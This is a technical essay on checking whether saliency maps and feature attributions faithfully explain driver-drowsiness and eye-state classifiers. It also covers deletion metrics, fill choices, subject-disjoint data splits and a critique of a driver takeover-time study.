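Suppose the verification engineer has a heat map for one image of a driver's eye. The classifier labelled the eye "closed" with a score of 0.90, and the map is plausible because it is bright along the eyelid. She can't compare it with the correct map because nobody has one, and if she already knew what the score depended on, she wouldn't need an explanation. She can only test things that should be true if the map is faithful, and it makes sense to start with the easiest test.

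Most of the evidence on these tests comes from general image recognition and medicine. The main exception is Florez-Zela's benchmark of six eye-state models.

### Randomising the weights

The engineer makes the map, replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, and makes the map again for the same image. If the two maps look alike, the original map can't have depended much on what the network learned.

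Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried this on general image classifiers. They randomised the layers one after another, starting from the output, and measured how similar each new map was to the original. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed. Guided backpropagation, which traces gradients back through the network but discards the negative ones, gave nearly the same map however many layers they randomised. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, failed in the same way.

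The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained model. In eye images, the strongest edges are the lid line, the lashes and the rim of the iris, so a method that traces edges will draw a convincing bright line along the eyelid for any network, trained or not.

Integrated gradients, the path-based sum that XRAI totals by region, gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, but the signs of the values no longer matched the original. Adebayo and colleagues didn't test XRAI itself, so it may do better. Still, anyone who relies on it, as two of the driver monitoring studies did, should run this test first.

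They also ran a version of the test that randomises the training labels. In driver monitoring, the engineer would shuffle the "open" and "closed" labels among the training images, train a second network until it had memorised them, and compare its maps with the real network's. This requires a full training run.

If the map changes, it depends on the trained weights, but it may still be wrong. A method that always highlighted the least important region would pass. A failure isn't conclusive either, because the results depend on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed this using images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on those images too. This design is worth copying because the engineer knows the right answer in advance. She could train a classifier on eye images in which a small symbol in the corner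 determines the label, then check that the map highlights the symbol and not the eyelid.

The test result can also depend on how one measures similarity. By one structural measure, Grad-CAM maps from a large network were about as similar to the originals as the guided maps were. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both randomisation tests to networks that locate objects, so a team can adapt them to the step that finds the driver's face.

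### Deleting and inserting regions

If the map is faithful, covering the regions it ranks highest should lower the score quickly. In a deletion test, the engineer covers the image bit by bit in the order of the map and records the score each time. Suppose she has two maps for the same image, and the "closed" score behaves as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Share of image removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
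| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Map A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Map B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

To summarise each row, she computes the area under the curve with the trapezoid rule, in which the two end values count half:

Area for A = 0.25 × (0.45 + 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05) = 0.2625

Dividing by the starting score of 0.90 gives about 0.29. The same calculation for map B gives 0.55, or about 0.61 after division. Lower is better, so map A does better on this test. She should also score some random rankings of the regions. If those average 0.60, map B is no better than chance.

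Insertion reverses the deletion test. She starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked regions first, so a good map makes the score rise quickly and gives a large area under the score curve. The two tests can disagree. In *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026), which studies networks that outline objects, insertion ranked the methods differently from deletion and tended to favour broader maps. The paper therefore uses insertion as a supplementary check and doesn't rank methods by it alone.

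A low area under the deletion curve shows that changing the highlighted regions changes this score on this image. Like the map itself, it doesn't show which property of those regions mattered. The deletion test can also miss a region that matters if the image contains another cue that can replace it. For example, if either the lid line or the shadow of the lashes is enough for the model to classify the eye as "closed", removing only one of them leaves the score unchanged.

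### How the fill changes the result

Removing part of an image means replacing it with something else, usually black, the average grey or a blurred copy, and this replacement also affects the score.

Suppose map A ranks the eyelid highest, map B ranks the dark frame of the driver's glasses highest, and the scores above came from a black fill. A black patch in the middle of a closed eye looks a bit like a pupil, so the "closed" score drops sharply, but a black patch over a black frame changes almost nothing. The engineer then repeats the test with a grey close to the driver's skin tone. The patch over the lid now looks like more lid, while the patch over the frame hides it. Map A might then give 0.90, 0.80, 0.45, 0.20 and 0.10, and map B 0.90, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. The areas become 0.54 for A and 0.39 for B, so map B scores better. Black exaggerates the effect of the lid and grey understates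 it, so neither fill is neutral.

Blur causes a different problem. If the classifier still gives a completely blurred eye a score of 0.60, even a perfect map can't bring the area much below 0.67, because the score can't fall below 0.60.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* measured this effect with real maps. It tested seven methods on one breast MRI classifier, using three fills plus attention masking, which drops a patch from the network's calculation and so needs no fill. Attention masking works only on transformers, a type of network that processes an image as a set of patches. These are some of the deletion areas:

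| Ranking | Black | White | Darkest value in the image | Attention masking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

In the paper, Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout switch rank depending on the fill, but this means little because the gaps are at most 0.010 and the confidence intervals overlap heavily. The comparison with a random ranking is more worrying. With a black fill, Grad-CAM beats random by 0.008 and HiResCAM does worse than random, so an engineer who tried only black would conclude that the maps were worthless. With attention masking, both beat random easily. The study used a single classifier that was right on only 57% of its test cases, so the exact figures may not apply to other models.

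Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, suggest an adversarial fill. They make a copy of the input with small changes chosen to push the model towards a mistake, then paste parts of that copy over the regions they want to remove. They compared this with a zero fill and with interpolation from neighbouring values, on six kinds of input drawn from images, sound and brain recordings. The explanation method rated most faithful with the adversarial fill was never the one rated most faithful with either of the other fills. Those two fills agreed on the most faithful method in four of the six cases.

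They also describe a check that works for any fill. The engineer ranks the regions at random, removes them from the top down and then from the bottom up, and repeats this many times. On average the two curves should coincide. If they don't, the fill is creating a difference that has nothing to do with the map. Hsieh and colleagues report that their own fill generally does best on this check. That is encouraging, but an adversarial fill may partly measure which regions are easiest to attack, and independent tests would help. Until one fill is clearly best, it is sensible to use at least two, include a random ranking, and report all the results.

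### Removing regions and retraining

Deletion tests share RISE's problem with unnatural images. One remedy is to retrain the network on covered images so that the test images resemble its training data. The engineer removes the regions the map ranks highest, say the top quarter, from every training and test image, trains a new network, and measures its accuracy. She then repeats the process with randomly chosen regions. If the map found the important regions, accuracy should fall further when those are removed than when random ones are. The best-known version of this test is ROAR (remove and retrain). *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* reports that several attribution methods scored close to random in the original ROAR benchmark.

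A clear fall in accuracy shows that the highlighted regions held information about the label that the rest of the image couldn't replace. But the test measures a new network, and the engineer needs to know about the one going into the vehicle. Suppose the vehicle's network relied on spectacle frames and the map correctly showed this. With the frames removed from the images, the new network would learn to use eyelids and stay accurate, so the map would seem to have failed the test even though it was faithful.

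The shape of the removed area can also reveal the label. If maps of closed eyes highlight a thin strip and maps of open eyes highlight a disc, the new network can use the shape of the hole to tell them apart, so accuracy stays high even though the highlighted pixels are gone.

Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Testing three methods at four removal levels, with three training runs for each combination, would take 36 runs. Retraining seems better suited to choosing an explanation method for a long project than to checking the maps for each release.

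### Repeating with new random seeds

Methods such as RISE use random masks, so the engineer should make the map again with new masks and the same network. If a bright patch moves from the lid to the eyebrow, nobody should base a decision on it. Florez-Zela found moderate agreement between maps when he mapped each of 64 eye images with three separate sets of 2,048 masks. He compared the maps by the rank order of their pixels and by the overlap of their brightest tenth. His main maps used twice as many masks, so they are probably somewhat steadier.

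Stability alone proves little. An edge detector gives the same picture every time.

The engineer can also retrain the network with a new seed and compare the maps, but a change is harder to interpret here because two equally accurate networks can depend on different features. PERCLOS and average blink length usually rise together in drowsy drivers, so one training run may produce a model that relies mostly on PERCLOS and the next a model that relies mostly on blink length. A faithful explanation would rank PERCLOS first for one model and blink length first for the other, so a ranking that stayed the same would be wrong about at least one of them.

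*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A complete ranking puts every feature above or below every other. The four-line core argument assumes only that equally good models can rely on different features. The practical answer for an engineer who can't separate the eye-closure measures is to give up completeness and report them as one group.

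### Comparing methods and metrics

The last usual test is to explain the same output with several methods. If Grad-CAM and RISE disagree about an eye image, at least one of them is misleading for the question being asked. Both may still be wrong when they agree, particularly if they share a weakness such as a tendency to highlight edges.

Faithfulness scores are comparable only between maps that explain the same thing. In the breast MRI study, Grad-CAM had a deletion area of 0.336 when it explained one particular class. When the researchers averaged its maps over all the classes, the area worsened to 0.475, against 0.512 for random. A method that can't target a class will therefore look bad beside one that can. Some metrics don't measure faithfulness. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* describes the Pointing Game, which checks whether a map agrees with the objects people have marked in the image.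 A map that scores well on it is plausible, but the model may still have used something else.

Even metrics that do aim at faithfulness can give opposite verdicts. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine three of them. Two are simple to write down for a set of highlighted features R:

comprehensiveness = score of the full input − score without R (higher is better)

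sufficiency = score of the full input − score with only R (lower is better)

The other, infidelity, measures the squared error in using the attributions to predict how the score will change under many small alterations. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the three can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can conflict. Suppose the score is 0.90 if either the eyelid or the lash shadow is visible and 0.10 if neither is, and the explanation highlights only the eyelid. Keeping only the eyelid leaves the score at 0.90, so sufficiency is 0, which is perfect. Removing only the eyelid also leaves the score at 0.90, so comprehensiveness is 0, which is very poor. Both results are correct because sufficiency tests whether the eyelid was enough to produce the output, while comprehensiveness tests whether it was needed.

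Shanklin and colleagues conclude that requiring an explanation to be "faithful" is not enough to determine a single metric, and that the choice must also depend on how the explanation will be used. Their case study is about the reasons lenders give for refusing credit. Their argument suggests that, in driver monitoring, a reviewer who wants to know whether the marked eye closures were enough to trigger the alert needs something like sufficiency, and an engineer who wants to know whether removing a reflection would prevent a false alarm needs something like comprehensiveness. I think this is right, so an assessor learns very little from a bare statement such as "we validated the faithfulness of the maps".

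Researchers have started to optimise attribution maps for the metrics used to test them. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), for example, computes attributions by optimising the insertion and deletion areas. If a supplier used such a method, a good deletion area would be weak evidence of faithfulness, because the supplier would have tuned the map to get it. The paper scores its maps with two different fills, and tests the best methods on the smallest deletion that changes the predicted class.

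### The benchmark of six eye-state models

Florez-Zela trained his six models on the MRL Eye dataset, which has 84,898 usable near-infrared images of 37 people. He used 26 people for training, six for validation and five for testing, with no person in more than one set. On the 9,377 test images, the models had F1 scores (a measure that combines precision and recall, averaged over the two classes) between 0.957 and 0.979, high enough that any of them would look ready to use if judged on F1 alone.

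He then made RISE maps for 500 of the test images, half open and half closed. To make the maps, he hid parts of each image on an 8-by-8 grid, keeping each cell with probability 0.5. For the deletion and insertion tests, he filled the missing pixels from a blurred copy of the image. All six models had classified all 500 images correctly, so the comparison is fair but leaves out the mistakes that an engineer most needs to explain.

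Normalised deletion areas ranged from 0.58 for EfficientNet-B0 to 0.91 for ShuffleNetV2. An area of 0.91 means that the score averaged about 91% of its starting value over the whole deletion. The RISE map may have been poor, or the network may have kept recognising blurred eyes, and the area can't distinguish between the two. The paper also gives no area for a random ranking for comparison.

Insertion had a related problem, because Florez-Zela normalised it by dividing by the difference between the scores for the original and the blurred image. If the original scores 0.97 and the blurred copy 0.95, the divisor is 0.02, which magnifies every fluctuation 50 times. He therefore counted a result as valid only if the difference was at least 0.05. Between 17.6% and 88.6% of images were valid, depending on the model. Only 49 images were valid for all six models, and 31 of those came from one person,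 so a comparison on them would mostly reflect that person's eyes.

The small number of test participants also limits the statistics. Images of one person resemble each other, so Florez-Zela treated the five participants, rather than the 500 images, as the independent units. His test calculates how often a difference as large as the observed one would appear if the sign of each person's result were random. Five people give 2⁵ = 32 patterns of signs. Even if one model beats another for all five, two of the 32 patterns are that extreme (all in its favour or all against it), so the smallest possible p-value is 2 ÷ 32 = 0.0625, and no difference, however large, could reach the usual 0.05 limit. With his correction for 15 pairwise comparisons, even the clearest difference would need at least ten test participants to count as significant, a modest number that future studies should plan for.

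Florez-Zela kept faithfulness out of his pass/fail requirements, which he calls gates, because the results depend on the fill, the maps were only moderately stable, insertion wasn't equally available for every model, and five people were too few. I agree. Nobody knows what safety benefit a limit such as "deletion area below 0.6" would bring, even though it would look rigorous.

The tests that mattered were a speed test and a safety screen. To pass the speed test, a model had to keep up with a 30-frame-per-second camera in 95% of runs. For the safety screen, the models were retrained on a second dataset, RT-BENE, which shows blinks in natural conditions, and tested on people who weren't in the training data. Each model had to recognise at least half of the open-eye frames and at least half of the blinks under each of 21 degradations, covering noise, blur and changes in brightness.

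| Model | Time for a pair of eyes (95th percentile) | Lowest share of either class recognised | Speed | Safety screen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 12.7 ms | 0% | Pass | Fail |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 23.6 ms | 18% | Pass | Fail |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 46.9 ms | 16% | Fail | Fail |
| EfficientFormer-L1 | 50.9 ms | 1% | Fail | Fail |
| DeiT-Tiny | 52.7 ms | 31% | Fail | Fail |
| RepViT-M1.0 | 64.1 ms | 0% | Fail | Fail |

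No model passed both gates, and Florez-Zela left the list of eligible models empty instead of relaxing the limits. The screen also failed any model that gave 95% or more of the frames the same label. That rule, as the paper defines it, seems to be a mistake, because about 96% of the frames show open eyes and a perfect classifier would fail. The rule didn't change the result, because all six models also missed the 50% requirement. The screen is a research benchmark and doesn't correspond to any regulatory limit.

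A model can have relatively faithful maps and still be unsafe. EfficientNet-B0 had the best deletion area, but under severe noise it labelled up to 84% of blinks as open eyes.

An earlier version of the benchmark combined accuracy, explainability, efficiency and robustness into one weighted score for four of these models. ShuffleNetV2 came first under all three sets of weights, including one called "Safety", and under about 75% of the weightings Florez-Zela later tried. But under severe noise, ShuffleNetV2 labelled every open eye in the screen as a blink, which in a van would give a PERCLOS of 100% for a driver who was wide awake.

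A weighted sum allows this because a strength in one column can offset a failure in another. Under the "Safety" weights, robustness counted for 30%, so a model with no robustness could still score 0.70 out of 1. ShuffleNetV2 had the worst deletion area of the six models in the RISE tests, but the earlier explainability figure didn't come from those tests. Including explainability in the total made the ranking look more thorough but didn't make the chosen model any safer.

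### The impossibility result

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit that better testing can't remove. It applies to attribution methods with two properties. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on reference inputs:

Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

An attribution method is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. Shapley values, as computed by SHAP, and integrated gradients have both properties, which people often cite as reasons to trust these methods.

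Suppose a model's only input is PERCLOS. The reference driver has a PERCLOS of 5% and a drowsiness score of 0.10, and the van driver has a PERCLOS of 15% and a score of 0.90. Completeness requires the attribution for PERCLOS to be 0.80. In one model, the score climbs steadily and reaches 0.95 at a PERCLOS of 16%. In another, it peaks at 12% and falls to 0.85 by 16%, perhaps because the highest readings in training came from alert people looking down. An engineer who sees only the attribution, which is 0.80 in both models, can't tell whether a slightly higher PERCLOS would raise or lower the score.

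The theorem generalises this under two assumptions. One is that the input can vary continuously around its current value and that some reference inputs lie outside the range of interest. The other is that the type of model is flexible enough to behave in any given way near the input and bend differently further away. Ordinary neural networks are. Then, for any local behaviour and any attribution value, some model has both. Anyone who uses the attribution alone to decide between two local behaviours therefore has:

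specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip meets the bound exactly, so the attribution guarantees nothing better than guessing. Two common readings of SHAP values are therefore unsafe. A positive value doesn't guarantee that raising the input raises the score, and a value of zero doesn't guarantee that the score ignores the input. The second misreading matters more in verification, where an engineer might take a zero beside "time of day" as proof that the model doesn't use it.

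The theorem covers every model a network could represent, including ones that training would never produce, so it might not hold for trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost all the experiments. Simpler local methods, such as plain gradients and LIME, sometimes did much better on tables of measurements, but on images every method was near chance. The image result is weaker evidence about heat maps than it might seem, because the experiments treated single pixels as features and a single pixel rarely matters.

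Despite the theorem, SHAP values still correctly divide up a total. For a model that is a weighted sum of indicators, the attributions also reveal its behaviour, because a given change in an indicator always changes the output by the same amount. Gradients still describe the effect of sufficiently small changes. The theorem doesn't cover Grad-CAM and RISE, which lack the two properties, but they have no comparable guarantee that they work.

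It also permits the most direct test, which is to change the input and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues give a formula for how many runs this takes. Suppose the score never changes faster than the input, with both on a scale from 0 to 1, and the engineer wants to know whether altering one indicator by up to 0.05 can move the score by 0.01. Five runs at random values would detect this about 92% of the time. For ten inputs changed together, such as ten pixels of a reflection, they estimate that detecting an effect more than 90% of the time takes about 20,000 runs. So with a handful of indicators, an engineer who can read the scores will usually get a better answer by varying PERCLOS and watching the output than by interpreting PERCLOS's Shapley value.

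## Using explanations to find faults during verification

An engineer verifying an eye-state classifier often starts with a few hundred misclassified images and no idea what they have in common. Explanations can suggest a cause but can't confirm it. If the heat maps are bright on people's glasses, the frames, lenses or reflections might be causing the errors, or the glasses might be irrelevant. To find out, the engineer has to change the suspected cause, keep everything else the same, and see whether the errors change.

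### From a pile of errors to a tested cause

Suppose a classifier misses closed eyes more often than its requirement allows. The engineer collects the closed-eye images that the classifier labelled "open" and a random sample of those it labelled correctly, from the same people where possible. She makes a heat map for each image with the same method and settings. Then she calculates how much of each map falls on the eyelid, the iris, the spectacle frame and the background, and groups the images by the region with the largest share. Measuring the maps is safer than scrolling through them, because people tend to remember the striking ones.

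The correct images are for comparison. Here the frame dominates the maps in 60% of the errors and 15% of the correct images. If it also dominated in 58% of the correct images, it probably wouldn't explain the errors. A correct image can also reveal a fault. If its map is brightest on the headrest, the engineer should investigate even though the label was right.

Next she writes down a suspected cause that a test could rule out: "A dark spectacle frame near the eye makes the classifier label closed eyes as open." "Glasses cause the error" would be too vague, because it doesn't distinguish the frame from the lenses, which can reflect the infrared lamps.

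To test this, she records 12 people with their eyes closed, with and without empty glasses frames. She takes 50 images of each person in each condition, keeping the camera, seat and lighting the same. Half the people start with the frames on. Closed-eye recall, the share of closed-eye images that the classifier labels "closed", is 0.94 without frames and 0.71 with them. Only the frames changed, so this is good evidence that they cause missed closures. If recall had been 0.94 and 0.93, she should have dropped the idea, even if the maps highlighted the frames.

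Adding frames digitally would be cheaper, but the classifier might react to traces of the editing. She could check for that by making an equally large edit that shouldn't matter, such as replacing a strip of cheek with similar skin.

A drop of this size could prevent a warning. The van driver's true PERCLOS was 15%, above the warning limit of 12%. If the classifier detects 94% of the closed-eye time and makes no other mistakes, it measures 14.1% and the warning sounds. If it detects only 71%, it measures 10.7% and the warning does not sound.

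If the engineer retrains the classifier with more images of people wearing frames, she has to repeat the paired test on people who were in neither the training data nor the first test, because she chose the fix after seeing how the classifier failed on images of the first 12 people. She also has to measure recall for open eyes, in case the new classifier is just more likely to label any eye closed. Her record of the suspected cause and both tests can later support the safety case, for which the heat maps alone would be weak evidence.

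### Why people are the unit of analysis

The paired test produced 600 images in each condition. If the engineer treats them all as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the drop of 0.23 runs from about 0.19 to 0.27. That is far too narrow, because 50 images of one person with closed eyes are nearly the same image 50 times. She should calculate one drop per person:

| People | Drop in closed-eye recall |
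| --- | --- |
| Eight people | 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.06, 0.08, 0.08, 0.08, 0.10 |
| Four people | 0.50, 0.54, 0.58, 0.62 |

The mean is still 0.23, but the standard deviation across people is 0.246, which gives:

standard error = 0.246 ÷ √12 = 0.071

interval = 0.23 ± 2.20 × 0.071 = 0.07 to 0.39

(2.20 is the multiplier for 12 people.) This interval is nearly four times as wide, and only approximate because the drops are so uneven. The engineer can still be confident that frames lower recall, because it fell for all 12 people. If falls and rises were equally likely, recall would change in the same direction for all 12 only about once in 2,000 tests. But she doesn't know how large the average drop would be among other drivers.

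The individual figures also show that nobody's loss was close to the overall average. Eight people lost 0.065 on average and four lost 0.56. Perhaps the frames sat lower on those four people's noses, so that the rim crossed the eyelid. She can test this new suspected cause by moving the frames up and down.

More images of the same 12 people would barely narrow the interval. *A Subject-Independent Temporal Framework for Behavioural Eye-Based Driver Drowsiness Detection* (Ajayi, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about its own data, which contain 65,929 video frames but only four drivers.

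### Models that recognise the driver

A model learns a shortcut when it relies on something that accompanied the right answer in its training data but won't reliably do so on the road. The driver's identity is a common shortcut. If most recordings of one man show him drowsy, a model can classify most of them correctly by recognising his face. When engineers split the video frames at random, his face is in both the training and test sets, so the shortcut raises the test score. A subject-disjoint split puts each driver in only one set, so the model can't use faces it learned in training to raise its test score.

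The clearest measurements of the difference come from sensors other than cameras. *The Effects of Individual Differences, Non-Stationarity, and the Importance of Data Partitioning* repeats a published experiment on brain recordings from 12 people in a driving simulator. The original experiment split one-second segments at random and reported 96.8% accuracy. The repeat reached 91% with everyone's segments mixed together, but only 54% when it held out each person in turn. Half the segments were labelled "fatigued", so 54% is barely better than guessing. All of a person's alert segments came from one five-minute stretch and all the fatigued ones from another, so a model in the mixed test could have scored well by recognising which stretch a segment came from.

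*Assessment of the Potential of Wrist-Worn Wearable Sensors for Driver Drowsiness Detection* compares heart-rate data from 27 drivers, measured with a wristband and an electrocardiogram (ECG). Each sample covered five minutes and started two seconds after the one before, so neighbouring samples shared about 99% of their data. A random split puts many of these near-copies in both the training and test sets.

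In *Gaze Zone Classification for Driving Studies Using YOLOv8 Image Classification*, Hermens, Anker and Noten (2024) trained models to tell from camera images which of nine zones a driver was looking at. For one driver, accuracy rose from 52.3% to 100% once they added his images to the training set.

| Task | People | Accuracy on people seen in training | Accuracy on unseen people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
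| Fatigue from brain signals | 12 | 91% | 54% |
| Drowsiness from a wristband | 27 | 92.13% | 73.39% |
| Drowsiness from an ECG | 27 | 97.37% | 78.94% |
| Gaze zone from a camera | 1 | 100% | 52.3% |

The wearable figures are for the best of several classifiers in each test, and they make performance on new drivers look better than it was. About 79% of the wristband samples and 81% of the ECG samples were "not drowsy". A model that always predicted "not drowsy" would have matched or beaten the best classifiers on new drivers, though this comparison is approximate because the study averaged its scores over drivers.

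Ajayi and colleagues tested camera-based drowsiness detection by holding out each of their four drivers in turn. The model they chose to examine used 30 frames of eye-openness measurements and was right 55.6% of the time. Always answering "drowsy" would have been right 53.0% of the time and would have beaten the model for two of the four drivers. The model caught between 55.7% and 94.3% of drowsy samples, depending on the driver. For the driver with the highest figure, more than half of the samples it labelled "drowsy" were not drowsy. They mention an earlier video model that reached 96.2% on the same dataset, but its training and test data were not explicitly split by driver. The two studies used different inputs and models, so the split may account for only part of the gap.

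Testing on people the model has already seen is sometimes appropriate. If a system will learn each driver's normal behaviour, the engineer needs to know how well it works both before and after it has done so. *Bidirectional Temporal Dynamics Modeling for EEG-based Driving Fatigue Recognition* (2026), another study of brain signals, evaluates the two cases separately, which seems right.

The model may also recognise the cabin. In *BATON* (2026), a benchmark for predicting when drivers hand control to the automation or take it back, nearly all drivers used their own vehicles. Holding out a driver therefore held out the vehicle too, and a fall in accuracy could come from the new driver or the new vehicle. The benchmark includes a separate split by vehicle model to help distinguish the two effects. A fleet could distinguish them better by recording the same drivers in several vans.

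*DriveDNA* (2026), a benchmark for identifying driving style, uses "leakage scores" to measure how well someone could predict the vehicle model, the particular drive or the driving conditions from a model's learned features. An engineer could apply this to an eye-state classifier by training a small second model to predict which van the driver is in from the classifier's internal features. If the second model succeeded, that would show only that the features contain information about the van. To learn whether the classifier uses that information, she would still have to test the same driver in a different van.

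In interviews reported in *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026), one practitioner described pooling images from several vehicles and splitting them at random, 70% for training and 30% for validation. Participants in design and verification roles said they had never encountered leakage in their daily work. They may be right, but leakage is easy to miss because it produces a good score instead of a failure. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026), from a neighbouring field, lists warning signs that include unusually high accuracy, very smooth learning curves and almost no confusion between classes. In *Keep Your AI-es on the Road* (2020), a study of distracted-driver images, the researchers grew suspicious because their results looked too good, and then moved all the images of five of the 26 drivers into the test set.

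### The Leeds takeover study

Driver identity can also leak into a model through a table of measurements, which matters for the following study. *It Matters Who Is Behind the Wheel* (Gonçalves, Pardo and colleagues, 2025) used SHAP to study what predicts how quickly drivers take back control from automation. The driver's training ranked above everything the camera measured. This result would matter for the design of driver monitoring systems if it held up, but the study can't establish that it does.

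They reused data from a driving simulator at the University of Leeds. The simulated car steered itself along a motorway at 70 mph while the driver watched the road. Each drive had ten automated stretches of 2 minutes 20 seconds, and each stretch ended with a tone and a red icon telling the driver to take over. In the critical events, the car was three or four seconds from a collision. During the automated stretches, the researchers covered the view with a grey screen for three seconds at a time, made the driver repeat the second-to-last number they had heard, or did both.

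Of the 34 participants, 15 worked night shifts and 12 had advanced driver training, for example as police or ambulance drivers. The final dataset had 105 takeovers by 33 people. Seeing Machines, which makes driver monitoring systems, funded the work and supplied the camera system, and two of its staff co-wrote the paper.

The model was XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees, each one correcting the errors of those before it. It predicted the time from the takeover request to the driver's first relevant steering or braking. Its inputs were camera measurements from the five seconds before the request, traits of the driver, and circumstances such as the order of the events. Gonçalves and colleagues shuffled the values of each input to see whether the predictions got worse. They dropped six inputs this way: gender, three measures of mirror glances, gaze entropy (how unpredictably the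 gaze is spread) and AttenD (a running score of visual distraction). These are the leading average SHAP values for the inputs that remained:

| Input | Average size of SHAP value |
| --- | --- |
| Advanced driver training | 0.215 |
| Blink amplitude–velocity ratio, a fatigue indicator | 0.126 |
| Order of the event in the drive | 0.093 |
| Driving experience | 0.089 |
| Age | 0.078 |
| Time looking at the road | 0.077 |
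| Sideways spread of gaze | 0.069 |

The ranking explains a model that fits only modestly, with a root-mean-square error of 0.343 seconds and an R² of 0.44. Predicting the average reaction time for everyone would therefore have given an error of about 0.46 seconds, so the model reduced the error by roughly a quarter. Gonçalves and colleagues also state that the model explained 35% of the variance. For a single set of predictions, explained variance can't be lower than R², so either the two figures describe different results or at least one is wrong.

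The larger problem is that each driver's training, experience and age are the same in all their takeovers. Among 33 people, age and years of experience together probably identify most individuals. If the training data include two takeovers by a 47-year-old with 29 years' experience, the model can predict the third from that driver's earlier reaction times. Gonçalves and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, which trains on 80% of the data and tests on the remaining 20%, five times. They don't say whether they kept all of a driver's takeovers in the same fold. If they assigned takeovers to folds at random, then when the model was tested on a takeover by a driver with three, at least one of that driver's other two would be in the training data about 96% of the time. Driver traits would then rank high even if driver training made no difference to reaction time.

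They could test this by rerunning the model with each driver confined to one fold. They could also give every driver a random number, the same for all their takeovers, and add it to the inputs. If the number ranked near the top, the model would be using it to tell drivers apart, and might be using age and experience the same way. Even with both checks, the estimated effect of advanced training would still depend on the 12 participants who had it, and they may differ from the others in age, experience or shift pattern.

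Age and driving experience usually rise together, so their order in the ranking is no more reliable than that of PERCLOS and blink length in the earlier example. Correlation also casts doubt on Gonçalves and colleagues' choice of inputs to remove. AttenD probably overlaps with time looking at the road. If it does, shuffling AttenD would do little harm because the model could use the other measure. Gonçalves and colleagues suggest that the removal of gaze entropy may mean cognitive load isn't directly related to takeover performance. But entropy might be a poor measure of load, or other inputs might have carried the same information.

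Ayoub, Du and colleagues (2021) also used XGBoost and SHAP in *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving*, but they worked with data from a meta-analysis and considered factors such as the lead time, the urgency of the situation and what the driver was doing instead of driving. A ranking covers only the inputs included in the model, so this study neither confirms nor contradicts the Leeds result.

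The ranking does show that advanced training moved this model's predictions the most on these 105 takeovers. Gonçalves and colleagues call their findings preliminary and say they used the model as an analysis tool, not as a predictor that would generalise. Even so, they suggest that systems could adapt their warnings to a driver's profile. Anyone who wants to give trained drivers more leeway should first compare trained and untrained drivers of similar age, experience and working hours. Better still, they could train a randomly chosen half of a new group and see whether that half reacts faster.

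### Glasses, eye shape, skin tone, light and camera position

Engineers can test some suspected causes of a fault by changing them while keeping the person the same. Hermens and colleagues found that models trained on drivers without glasses did badly on the same drivers wearing them. Training on both kinds of image restored near-perfect accuracy. Recordings of a man in a parked car, with and without sunglasses, showed the same pattern. In a living room, changing a person's jacket lowered accuracy by 5–10%, although the task was only to tell where the person was looking or pointing. These results are good evidence that the faults exist, because the person stayed the same, but they cover too few people to show how common the faults are.

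Comparing camera positions is even cleaner, because two cameras can record the same blink. The 100-Driver dataset has four camera views, day and night images and several vehicles. *Enhancing Cross-Dataset Performance of Distracted Driving Detection With Score Softmax Classifier* (2023) uses it to train on one view, lighting condition or vehicle and test on another. Lighting is harder to isolate because people squint in bright light. An engineer who brightens the lighting should measure the lid gap separately, or she may mistake a real change in the eyes for a classifier fault.

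A person's eye shape and skin tone don't change between recordings, so the engineer has to compare different people. She should match the groups for glasses, lighting and camera angle, and calculate one recall figure per person. If recall varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.15, she needs about 36 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.10. The EU drowsiness test requires only ten people in total, so it can't be expected to reveal a difference of that size.

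Published drowsiness studies do little to fill the gap. *Challenges of Driver Drowsiness Prediction* (2021) found that most used participants of a single ethnicity and that many didn't report ethnicity. The evidence on age was contradictory. One model worked better for people over 40, but another worked worse for older people.

*Detecting inter-sectional accuracy differences in driver drowsiness detection algorithms* (2019) reports that models trained on public data generalise poorly to people with dark skin. Models trained on two of the public datasets scored 50% on a more representative one, no better than guessing. Models trained on a third dataset seemed to do well overall but failed systematically on certain groups, which a team looking only at average accuracy would have missed. The paper also introduces a visual method for finding such groups when nobody has recorded the participants'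 ethnicity.

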